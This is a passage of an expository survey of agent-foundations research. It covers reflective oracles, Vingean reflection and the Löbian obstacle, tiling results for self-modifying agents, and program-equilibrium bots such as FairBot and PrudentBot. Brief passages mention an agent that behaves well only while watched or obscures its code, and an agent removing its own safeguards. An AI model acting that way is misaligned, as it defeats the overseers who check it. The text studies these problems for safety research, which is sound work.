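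- If b were greater than ½, Anna would always play heads. Then a = 1, so Ben would always play tails and b would be 0, which is a contradiction.
- If b were less than ½, Anna would always play tails. Then a = 0, so Ben would always play heads and b would be 1, another contradiction.
- So b = ½. By the same argument, a = ½.

Each player now knows the exact probability of each move the other might make, but not which one the other will choose. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

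More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. In the cap-swapping game, both players would keep their caps.

When a game has several equilibria, the players need to share an oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each has to choose a side. Both keep left under one reflective oracle and right under another. If the drivers consult different oracles, they may crash because each confidently mispredicts the other's choice.

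### A class that contains its own best replies

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses reflective oracles to build a class of every strategy that a program can carry out with the help of one shared oracle, including all the computable strategies. Because the oracle answers questions about programs that consult it, a program can use the same oracle to compute the best reply to a prior over this class. The best reply is therefore in the class too.

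The oracle also handles programs in the class that may never finish. If a program outputs heads 40% of the time and tails 30%, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle treats its probability of heads as some definite number between 40% and 70%. Every program then represents a complete strategy, so a prior can include them all.

Wyeth and colleagues say that this earlier work concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know, and didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their own solution shows that in a known, computable game that repeats forever, Bayesian players with a suitable prior over the whole class eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up choosing heads about half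 the time, though Bayesian reasoning doesn't require them to randomise.

This doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem, because the class fails his third condition. One of its randomised strategies goes through a list of all programs and, in each round, uses the oracle to avoid the move that the next program on the list would make. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears on that list, so each makes at least one move that the randomised strategy would never make.

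For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling. A player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. A plain Bayesian player may avoid experiments that look too risky and so never learn that it is wrong. With Thompson sampling, the probability that a player is making a nearly best reply approaches 1.

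The strategies are also limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right answer, although nobody can tell how close they are at any given time. For example, a program can guess whether another program ever stops by running it and answering "never stops" until it stops, and "stops" from then on. The final guess is always right, but someone who still sees "never stops" after a year can't tell whether the answer will change. Reflective oracles can therefore be approximated on a computer, but a predictor with a deadline has the same problem as with logical induction.

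### Learning part of a strategy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends these methods by constructing a predictor whose forecasts depend on an oracle, and an oracle whose answers have to match what the predictor would compute. It proves that such a pair exists.

Kusum's own result does not require the predictor to have a complete hypothesis about the agent. Suppose every second move in a sequence of heads and tails copies the move before it, while the other moves follow no computable rule. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn the copying rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed how to use the predictor's own forecasts to choose the other moves so that it remains uncertain about the copied ones. Kusum proves that a version with a reflective oracle does learn the rule, whatever determines the other moves.

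The theorem also covers rules that give only a range, such as "heads has a probability between 60% and 80% here". It limits how often the forecast can fall outside the range by more than ε. The expected number of such errors is at most

(K + C) × ln 2 / (2ε²),

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule and C is a constant that depends on the predictor and the coding system. If K + C is 100 bits and ε is 0.1, the predictor makes at most about 3,500 such errors on average, even in an endless sequence. The bound doesn't say when they will happen, so one of them could still come at an important moment.

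A predictor might well know only part of a much stronger agent's strategy, such as how it replies to one opening. Kusum's theorem shows that a predictor doesn't need to understand the rest to learn that part, but the theorem applies only to predictors that have the oracle.

### Equal players only

A shared reflective oracle solves the problem only for players of equal power. If Ben has the oracle and Anna has only an ordinary computer, he can include her program in his prior and work out what it will do. But she may be unable to compute any of his strategy's predictions, in which case she can't use that strategy as a hypothesis. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify assuming that real players share an oracle, though they suggest the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

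In matching pennies, Anna can protect herself without predicting Ben. If she tosses a fair coin that he can't foresee, she wins half the rounds on average, however much computing power he has. A weaker chess player has no such easy protection. Deep Blue would quickly beat her if she moved at random, and a strategy good enough to draw against it would be far too hard for her to find.

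## Why is a change to one's own system easier to predict than another agent's actions?

An agent that improves its own system chooses what its stronger successor will be like, so it can reject changes whose effects it can't predict. For example, a programmer considering whether to let her chess program search two moves deeper can try to work out whether the new version will always make legal moves and whether it will win more games. If she can't find out, she can keep the old version. A club player facing Deep Blue doesn't have that option, because she has to move even if she doesn't understand her opponent.

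The programmer is engaged in Vingean reflection. She needs to establish that every move the program plays is legal, but not that it will play a particular move, such as knight to f3. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent could reliably reason this way about later versions of itself, even if they are far more intelligent than it is.

Abram Demski explains in *Seeking Collaborators* why the agent has to reason without naming specific actions. It is easy to trust someone if you can anticipate everything they will do, but that isn't realistic. He thinks reflective oracles fail to solve the problem for the same reason. Anna and Ben could get exact probabilities for each other's moves only because the oracle let a program look ahead to the output of any program, including itself.

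### An agent that acts only on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a simple agent with three parts:

- A fallback policy gives a default action for anything the agent might observe. It can be as cautious as "do nothing".
- A suggester looks for a better action. It is clever, but the agent doesn't fully trust it, so it has to supply a formal proof that its action has at least as much expected utility as the default.
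- A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action. Otherwise it takes the default.

If the agent's proof system proves only true statements, even an unreliable suggester can't make the agent do worse than its fallback policy.

Rewriting itself is just one more action that the suggester can propose. Suppose the agent is considering a successor built in the same way, perhaps with a better suggester. The agent, now a parent, would like to argue as follows:

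1. The successor's code shows that, whatever it observes, it will take either its own default action or an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. If it has proved that an action is at least as good, the action is at least as good.
3. So whatever the successor observes, it will do at least as well as its own fallback policy.
4. That fallback policy is at least as good as what the parent would do by default now.
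5. So making the change is at least as good as the parent's default.

For example, the successor may face an easy position or a hard one, each with a probability of 45%. There is also a 10% chance that something interferes, such as a power cut, and the successor never gets to choose. Its default actions have an expected utility of 0.8 in the easy position and 0.6 in the hard one, and a power cut leaves 0.5. The total is

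0.45 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68.

If the parent's own default is worth 0.65, the parent can approve the change without knowing what the successor will do in either position. This is because the successor will depart from its defaults only when it has proved that doing so loses no value.

Step 2 is the difficult one because the parent can't check the successor's proofs one by one. The successor hasn't found them yet, so the parent has to trust them in general.

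### Löb's theorem

If the successor uses the same proof system as its parent, step 2 requires that system to prove, for each relevant statement S, "if S is provable, then S is true". This requires more than believing what the system proves, which anyone who uses it already does. By Löb's theorem, published in 1955, a system that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" also proves S itself. The theorem applies to any system that can prove basic facts about its own proofs, including ordinary arithmetic.

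The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and states: "if L is provable, then S is true." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences. A system that proves "if S is provable, then S is true" can then reason like this:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then the system can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof.
2. L states that S is true if L is provable. Putting the two together, the system can prove S.
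3. So if L is provable, S is provable.
4. If S is provable, S is true. So if L is provable, S is true.
5. That is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
6. L is therefore provable, and by step 4, S is true.

The argument works for any S, so a parent that trusted every proof in its own system would prove every sentence, including "0 = 1", and its proofs would be worthless. Limiting the trust to comparisons between actions doesn't help much. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the parent would then prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's default, so the verifier would approve any action, including giving away the queen for nothing.

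The parent can avoid this by using a system that doesn't trust itself, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. But then it can't complete step 2. It knows that its successor will act only on proofs, yet it can't conclude that those actions will be good. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. It prevents an agent from approving even obviously safe changes. An outside observer who trusts ZFC can see that such a change is fine, so the obstacle isn't evidence that the successor is dangerous.

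The obstacle also depends on the parent being unable to predict the successor's actions. If the parent could predict each action and its proof, it could check every proof itself and wouldn't need step 2.

### Successors with weaker proof systems

A system can prove that a weaker system is trustworthy. System 0 is ZFC, and system 1 is ZFC plus axioms stating that whatever system 0 proves is true. System 2 adds the corresponding axioms about system 1, and so on. A parent that uses system 7 can approve a successor that uses system 6, because system 7's axioms state that whatever system 6 proves is true, which supplies step 2.

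Fallenstein and Soares don't find this very satisfactory, because the agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches system 0. Starting with a higher number only delays the problem. An agent that started with system 1,000,000 and rewrote itself once a minute would reach system 0 in just under two years. Starting with a system that trusts all the numbered ones doesn't help either, because the first successor has to use one of them. Each successor can also prove less than its parent, which is odd because successors are meant to be improvements.

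The obstacle also affects earlier designs such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is better than carrying on as it is. The machine can't prove that a successor with the same proof system is trustworthy. According to Fallenstein and Soares, it also can't prove that carrying on is worse than the alternatives. An agent with an inconsistent proof system could accept any suggestion, including, by luck, the best one. The machine can't prove that its own system is consistent, so it can't rule out that, if it carries on, it will accept the best suggestion in this way.

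### The procrastination paradox

Another response is to try to let the agent trust its later self without Löb's theorem making its proofs worthless. But trust can also go wrong without any contradiction. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will be in the same situation tomorrow. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will get pressed later, so it concludes that it can wait today. It can reason the same way every day, so the button may never get pressed.

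The agent reasons in the same way every day and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. It requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough, so it doesn't depend on the details of formal proof. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities, but it had almost the same problem.

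An agent that uses ZFC presses the button because it can't prove that waiting is just as good. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as what solves the paradox in ZFC, and warn that any way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The paradox arises only when a goal has no deadline and loses no value through delay, so many real goals are less vulnerable to it. If someone has to press the button by Friday, the agent running on Friday can't leave it to a successor. If each day's delay reduces the value by 10%, pressing today is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so no sound argument can show that waiting is as good.

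### Waterfalls and model polymorphism

Herreshoff's "waterfall" reverses the order of trust. System 1 trusts system 2, system 2 trusts system 3, and so on without end, so successors never run out. Just adding axioms that say each system trusts the next fails, because system 1 can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in system 2 by raising the system numbers in it by one. System 1 therefore trusts itself, and Löb's theorem applies.

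To prevent this, each system trusts the next only if a certain number doesn't encode a proof that set theory is contradictory. A system can check any particular number, but it can't prove that no number encodes such a proof. This stops the conversion, but it also makes the systems prove that some number does encode one, which hardly any mathematician believes.

In 2013, Fallenstein found a version in which all the systems prove only true statements. The systems accept each other's proofs only for claims of the form "for every time t, P holds up to t", where a computer can check P for each t. For example, P could be "the AI does not destroy the world". An agent that values results less the later they come can state its whole goal in this form, so Fallenstein and Soares think it can justify an endless series of rewrites.

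Model polymorphism lets a parent and its successor use the same system. The system includes a number k but does not specify its value. If the successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps, provided k is above zero. Someone outside the system can show that it stays consistent however large k is, so the agents can in effect plan for any number of steps.

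*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of discussions at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop, compares these proposals. It includes a "consistency waterfall" modified to avoid the procrastination paradox.

| Proposal | Allows endless successors? | Avoids endless delay? | Trusts its own code unchanged? | Trusts a copy's answer to its present problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
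| Original waterfall | Yes | No | No | No |
| Consistency waterfall | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Model polymorphism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The "No" entries for unchanged code come from a problem with strict safety rules. An agent that can't prove it will be safe in the future may prefer to destroy itself now. A waterfall agent can avoid this by becoming a slightly different successor, but then it wants to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code. Model polymorphism doesn't have this problem, though Yudkowsky objected that it passes the test only because time automatically changes the agent in the required way.

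The last column concerns an agent that faces a difficult decision and sees an exact copy of itself decide the same question. The agent knows that the copy acts only on proofs, so it could save time by imitating the copy's choice. None of the three designs allows this. A commenter was glad, because an agent that imitated its copies might also accept an action just because it was told it was about to take it. The summary therefore includes the condition that the copy worked out its decision for itself, or that the chain of imitation goes back to a copy that did.

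Agents can also have trouble trusting their own past proofs. Suppose an agent runs out of memory and writes a difficult theorem in a notebook. A week later, it can conclude from the note that it once proved the theorem, but Löb's theorem prevents it from concluding that the theorem is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested that the agent act on "this is provable" or "it is provable that this is provable" just as it would act on the theorem. This solves the notebook problem but not the Löbian obstacle.

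### Expected utility instead of proof

Demski has lost interest in this approach. He thinks it is better to study whether an agent expects its later choices to be good than to make it prove that every action is safe. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use this fact in *Understanding Trust* (2025) to prove what they call tiling results. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them. One agent trusts another's decision if, given the chance to modify that decision, it doesn't prefer to.

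The agents that Demski and colleagues study follow updateless decision theory, the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it learned its present situation. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses its entire policy at once. Its tiling result relies on the fact that any policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that behaves the same way outwardly without self-modification. They assume a fair world, in which only outward behaviour affects the outcome, so the two policies are worth the same and the agent has no reason to prefer the one with self-modification.

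They aren't satisfied with this result, because the agent has already made all its decisions and never has to trust a later one. A realistic agent can't decide everything in advance. With only 50 possible observations and two actions for each, it would have to compare about 10¹⁵ policies.

UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere. This makes it more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example by Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent assigns probability p to its other choice being red, pressing green is worth $10 × (1 − p) and pressing red is worth $5 × p. It therefore presses red if p is above two-thirds, even though pressing green twice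 would pay double. Such an agent would have a good reason to modify itself.

The main theorem assumes such problems away. It says that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given five assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to one other observation, and the new response isn't itself a self-modification.
- Forcing a response by self-modification is worth the same as having that response anyway.
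- The later response that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination of present and later responses.
- The agent knows that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it doesn't know which actions the rule will select.
- The agent expects the choice it leaves to the rule to be at least as good as any choice it could specify now. Demski and colleagues call this Faith in Joint Argmax.

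Suppose a chess program could commit itself now to sacrificing its queen next turn if the opponent castles. By the assumption about forcing, the commitment is worth the same as making the sacrifice without one, so it can't be better than the best combination of a move now and a reply next turn. The program expects its decision rule to find a reply at least that good, and it knows that it will follow the rule. It can therefore conclude, without predicting its reply, that it has nothing to gain by committing itself.

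### How strong is the assumption of faith?

It rules out a program that estimates a 70% chance of winning if it leaves its next move open but 75% if it commits to a queen sacrifice. Such a program would have a reason to bind its later self. To be sure of avoiding this, a program must rate its next move at least as highly as the best available move before it has worked out what its next move will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and they admit that this almost violates the requirement that a parent needn't predict its successor.

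The assumption is especially hard to meet for an agent with limited computing power. Demski and colleagues would like to use logical induction for such agents, but a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. An agent following updateless decision theory does what looks best according to its earliest beliefs, which is a poor way to choose if those beliefs were arbitrary. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace the assumption with an error that averages out to zero as the agent learns.

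Demski and colleagues present their results as mathematical sketches and expect realistic versions to need some limits on self-modification. One reason is that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

The theorem also assumes that every self-modification is certain to work. Demski relaxed this assumption in a later paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to real life, where an agent might damage its own hardware while doing something else. Demski regards the change as an incremental improvement.

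This stability result gives conditions under which an agent won't remove its own safeguards. It covers only self-modifications that force particular responses, not improvements like the programmer's change, which gives her program more computing power and should make it play better. To decide whether to accept that kind of change, an agent still needs something like the argument from proofs, or good evidence that the new version does better.

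### What an agent knows about its own system

Despite these problems, an agent changing its own system usually starts with several advantages over one that faces a stranger.

An agent changing its own system knows the goal, because it judges the change by its own goal. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer who sees only a stranger's behaviour can't rule out that the stranger is trying to lose and choosing badly. The agent also knows the design it starts from. If a new version of a chess program differs only in how deeply it searches, the part that discards illegal moves is unchanged, and the earlier proof that this part works still holds.

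More importantly, the agent chooses the change and can decline it. Suppose it considers 1,000 possible changes and can prove only ten of them safe. It can adopt one of the ten and ignore the rest, even though many of those may also be safe. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the agent only needs to find one safe program, not judge every program correctly. A chess player, by contrast, can't replace an opponent whose behaviour they can't predict.

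Another agent may also have a reason to mislead. It might behave well while someone is watching, or write its code so that proofs are hard to find. A suggester inside an agent could mislead too, so the design with a suggester and a verifier doesn't assume the suggester is trustworthy. The agent can require a proof and reject any suggestion without one, but a player can't reject her opponent's actions in this way.

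These advantages come in degrees. Some agents can't write out their own goals, and a person who decides to take up meditation doesn't have the source code of her brain. An opponent's goal, on the other hand, may be obvious, as it was when Deep Blue played to win. Proofs about a successor's code also don't cover the world in which it will run. Fallenstein and Soares note that formal logic suits reasoning about source code but not about the physical environment, and they assume that the parent has the right probabilities for what its successor will observe. Someone with a good model of a simple opponent may therefore make better forecasts than an agent that is redesigning itself for an unfamiliar job.

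### Is it because the system is one's own?

A successor's exact actions are as hard to predict as those of any equally strong agent. Suppose the programmer finishes her new chess program, then gives a complete copy of the code to a rival who has to play against it. Neither can work out its next move in time, but only the rival needs to. Both have the same code, so their situations must differ in what each needs to know and what each can do about it.

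A change to one's own system is easier to predict because the agent controls the design and knows the goal. This advantage doesn't require the program to be one's own. A customer who can send a stranger's program back until it passes a check is in much the same position as a parent with a successor. But an agent forced to accept a change it didn't design, with an unknown effect on its goals, is not much better off than someone facing a stranger.

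Predicting an agent's present decision can even be harder for the agent itself. It may find a shortcut, but it can't simulate its entire decision process before deciding. The agent is both predictor and chooser, so it faces the same problem that keeps Lewis and Richardson's predictor and chooser from both finishing.

An agent also has to be uncertain about its action to choose in the usual way. To compare moves A and B, it calculates the expected utility of each on the assumption that it makes that move. If it were already certain that it would play A, playing B would have a probability of zero, and the standard formula for conditional probability would require dividing by zero. Demski and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the agent knows its decision rule but doesn't yet know in detail what policy the rule will select. It knows roughly the same about a successor.

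### Two logical inductors

Demski is most interested in a case between trusting oneself and trusting a stranger. People design AI systems, but much less completely than the agents in these theorems design their successors. In *Abram Demski*, a profile for the research mentoring programme MATS, he proposes modelling this relationship with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI. He asks when one should trust the other.

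Garrabrant and colleagues proved in 2016 that a logical inductor learns to trust its own later prices. This is a kind of Vingean reflection, because the inductor expects those prices to be better without knowing what they will be. It has no such guarantee about a different inductor's prices.

The human inductor can still learn from the AI inductor's record. Suppose the AI inductor has priced 1,000 statements at about 80 cents, and people have since settled all of them. If about 800 turned out to be true, the human inductor has good reason to raise its own price for the next such statement from 50 cents to 80. If only 500 were true, it should ignore the AI's price. But people most need help with statements they can't settle themselves, and a record on easier statements may not carry over to those.

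Accurate prices would also show people only what the AI believes. To trust its decisions, they need to know whether it is pursuing what they want, and they may not be sure what they want themselves. Demski notes that a well-known approach to teaching AI systems human values assumes that people already know those values, and he hopes to develop a model in which they don't. In that model, the human inductor would judge a successor while still working out what goal the successor should serve.

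## How can agents that read each other's code predict each other?

In the cap-swapping game, Bill does best to give his cap away if Rose will give hers if and only if he gives his. But he has to know that she follows this rule. Suppose each writes a program to choose for them, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing. Bill's program can then check Rose's rule by reading her program's code, and hers can check his in the same way.

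In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and outputs a move. If Bill submits program p and Rose submits program q, Bill's program plays p(q), the move p outputs after reading q, and Rose's plays q(p). The payoffs are those of the original game. Tennenholtz (2004) defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs from which neither player can gain by submitting a different one. It is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, but the resulting moves need not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

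### Programs that recognise their own copies

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. The economists Howard and McAfee had each described such a program in the 1980s.

If Bill and Rose both submit CliqueBot, they swap caps and get 3 each. If Rose submits anything else, Bill's program keeps his cap, and the most she can get is 1. Bill is in the same position, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

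Now suppose Rose types an extra comma into a comment, a part of the code that the computer ignores. Each program reads a text that differs from its own by one character, so both defect and each player gets 1. Two CliqueBots written in different programming languages would also defect against each other. Bill could add a list of acceptable texts to his program, but he would have to work out which programs belong on it.

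A program can compare two texts of a million characters in about a million steps, so even a very weak player can use CliqueBot. A stronger player can get CliqueBot to cooperate only by submitting the same program, and then her program is no more capable than the weaker player's.

Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible, but program equilibria don't all divide the gains equally. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) describes a theorem that Tennenholtz proved with this kind of text comparison. It covers any payoffs that the players could get by choosing their moves independently, at random if they like. Some program equilibrium gives them those payoffs if each player gets at least as much as they could secure when the others try to minimise their payoff. In the cap game, each player can secure 1 by keeping their cap. In one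 equilibrium, Bill always gives his cap and Rose gives hers half the time, so he gets 1.5 on average and she gets 3.5.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more flexible program would recognise cooperation in code it hasn't seen. It could try running the other program, but as in matching pennies, two programs that run each other never finish.

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which instead tries to prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The proof must be in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

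Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they gave a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science students and faculty. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% predicted that the programs would reach the end of their search without finding a proof, and so would defect.

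In fact the programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. Let A be the statement that Bill's FairBot cooperates with Rose's, and B the statement that Rose's cooperates with Bill's. The argument runs:

1. The code of Bill's program shows that if B is provable, A is true. The code of Rose's shows that if A is provable, B is true.
2. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable.
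3. By step 1, A and B are both true.
4. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
5. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".
6. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

No step of the proof requires either program to finish its search before the other. The proof is finite because it uses the self-referring sentence from the proof of Löb's theorem, which here is "if this sentence is provable, both programs will cooperate". People often mistakenly imagine a proof that follows Bill's program as it follows Rose's program as it follows Bill's, which would be infinitely long. FairBot works because of Löb's theorem, although the same theorem is an obstacle for a parent that wants to trust its successor's proofs.

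Mutual defection would seem just as consistent as mutual cooperation, and the outcome depends on which kind of proof the programs act on. Critch and colleagues also describe CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which searches for a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, by the same argument with the moves swapped, even though CUPOD looks more generous than FairBot because it never defects against a program that cooperates. Their owners get 1 each, compared with 3 each for the owners of two FairBots.

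Small differences in code don't stop two versions of FairBot from cooperating. They can cooperate even if they are written in different languages, or if they search for proofs in different formal systems, provided those systems share enough trustworthy reasoning.

### PrudentBot and other modal agents

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever it reads. FairBot gets 3 when it could have had 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake, and compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate and make its host much sicker but almost certainly won't. The virus is technically cooperating, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

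PrudentBot, their improved version, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test. The table shows the payoffs in the cap game, with the left-hand program's payoff first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
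| CliqueBot | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| PrudentBot | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

The second test needs a stronger proof system. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot won't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot therefore has to assume that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot runs this test in Peano Arithmetic with that assumption added as an axiom.

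FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about how the other program acts towards it and towards certain simpler agents. It therefore treats two programs alike if they provably always make the same moves, even if their code differs. CliqueBot doesn't, so it isn't a modal agent. The definitions of two modal agents determine the moves they make against each other, and two of the researchers wrote a program that works out those moves.

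PrudentBot needs the test against DefectBot or a similar one. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent considers only how the other program treats it, and cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with such an agent, so it can't tell them apart.

No modal agent is best against every opponent. For any two modal agents that ever act differently, a third cooperates with one and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues also describe a family of opponents called WaitFairBot. Each is willing to cooperate, but proving that it will requires extra consistency axioms, and later members of the family require more of them. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with all members beyond some point, because its own reasoning uses too few of these axioms. Barasz and colleagues only sketch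 the proof.

### Searches that have to stop

These agents can search forever, so nobody could run them. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) limits FairBot to proofs of at most k characters. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and concludes that two such FairBots cooperate whenever k is above some threshold.

As the search budget k grows, it soon exceeds the length of the proof, which grows much more slowly. The main argument works for every k, so one can write it once and fill in the number for a particular budget. The number takes up little space, since even a billion has only 30 binary digits.

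Critch's result depends on assumptions about how efficiently a system can reason about its own proofs. Duclaux and colleagues prove what they need for one specific system, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the result. Neither theorem gives the size of the threshold.

Critch proves that programs following FairBot's principle cooperate whenever both budgets exceed a threshold, even if the budgets differ. If that threshold were a million characters, a program with a budget of two million would cooperate with one that had two trillion. But the theorem also requires each program to search further when its opponent's code is longer, and the extra search has to grow faster than the length of that code. A weak player may therefore be unable to meet this condition if the stronger player submits an enormous program.

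A FairBot limited to proofs of ten characters can't prove anything useful, so it defects whatever code it reads. A stronger FairBot can't prove that the weaker one will cooperate, so it defects too. Both players get 1, so the weaker player's limit also hurts the stronger one.

CUPOD makes the opposite mistake, cooperating when its proof search is too short. Critch and colleagues point out that with a limit of ten characters, it can't prove even that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets nothing. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. A player with little computing power is safer using FairBot, which may miss a chance to cooperate but can't end up cooperating for nothing in return at any budget.

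Even specialists can misjudge these programs. Critch and colleagues described one that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect", and said that it would cooperate with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against everyone if its budget is large enough. If the program finds a proof of the conditional, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the conditional true, so the conditional is self-fulfilling in the way Löb's theorem requires.

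### FairBot against CUPOD

Löb's theorem doesn't settle what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Critch and colleagues, who call the limited FairBot DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), conjectured in 2022 that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate. They saw a gap in the obvious argument from the programs' apparent symmetry, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in a program doesn't swap them inside its proof checker.

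Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap in 2026 by designing a proof system that treats the two moves exactly alike. If both programs have the same budget, the argument is:

1. Swapping the two moves throughout FairBot's code turns it into CUPOD.
2. Swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
3. So FairBot finds a proof that CUPOD will cooperate exactly when CUPOD finds a proof that FairBot will defect.
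4. If both found their proofs, FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. This can't happen, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects.
5. So neither finds a proof. FairBot defects by default, and CUPOD cooperates by default.

This is now a theorem for that system at every shared budget, but it is still a conjecture for systems that don't treat the moves alike.

The argument doesn't cover unequal budgets, but some cases are easy to work out. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, so a program with a budget of ten characters can't prove anything about the other program. A program with a large budget can prove that the smaller-budget program has this limit.

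| | CUPOD has 10 characters | CUPOD has a large budget |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot has 10 characters | FairBot defects, CUPOD cooperates | Both defect |
| FairBot has the same large budget | Both cooperate | FairBot defects, CUPOD cooperates |

In the bottom row, CUPOD's owner gets 3 with the tiny budget and 0 with the large one. The weaker version does better because FairBot can easily prove what that version will do. Against DefectBot, though, the tiny budget gets her 0 instead of 1.

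### Why is it hard to prove that a search will fail?

When the budgets are equal and large, CUPOD cooperates, but FairBot can't prove this within its budget. CUPOD cooperates only because its search fails, and a proof of that failure can be longer than the search's limit. In principle, checking every possible proof up to the limit would always confirm the failure, but there are very many proofs to check.

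Duclaux and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that searches, within a limited budget, for a proof that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it defects, and the statement that it will defect is true, but no proof of it fits within the budget.

Limits on proof search also affect PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues say that all their theorems hold for agents with limited searches if the parameters are right. But suppose two PrudentBots can each search only proofs of up to k characters for both tests. Each then has to prove, within k characters, that the other's search of k characters would fail against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that the two programs either both cooperate or both defect, but nobody knows which, because the answer depends on an unsolved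 problem in logic about how long a proof must be to show that a system has no proof of a contradiction within n characters. A program with a vastly higher limit could confirm that a weaker program's search had failed, but the weaker program might be unable to do the same in return.

### Simulation that might stop at any level

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that needs no proofs. According to Cooper and colleagues, it cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move.

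If both players submit this program, each simulation may start another, but every run has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating. Each earlier run then copies the move of the run it started, so both programs always cooperate. The chain averages 1/ε runs, counting the first. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and about 0.6% of chains are longer than 100.

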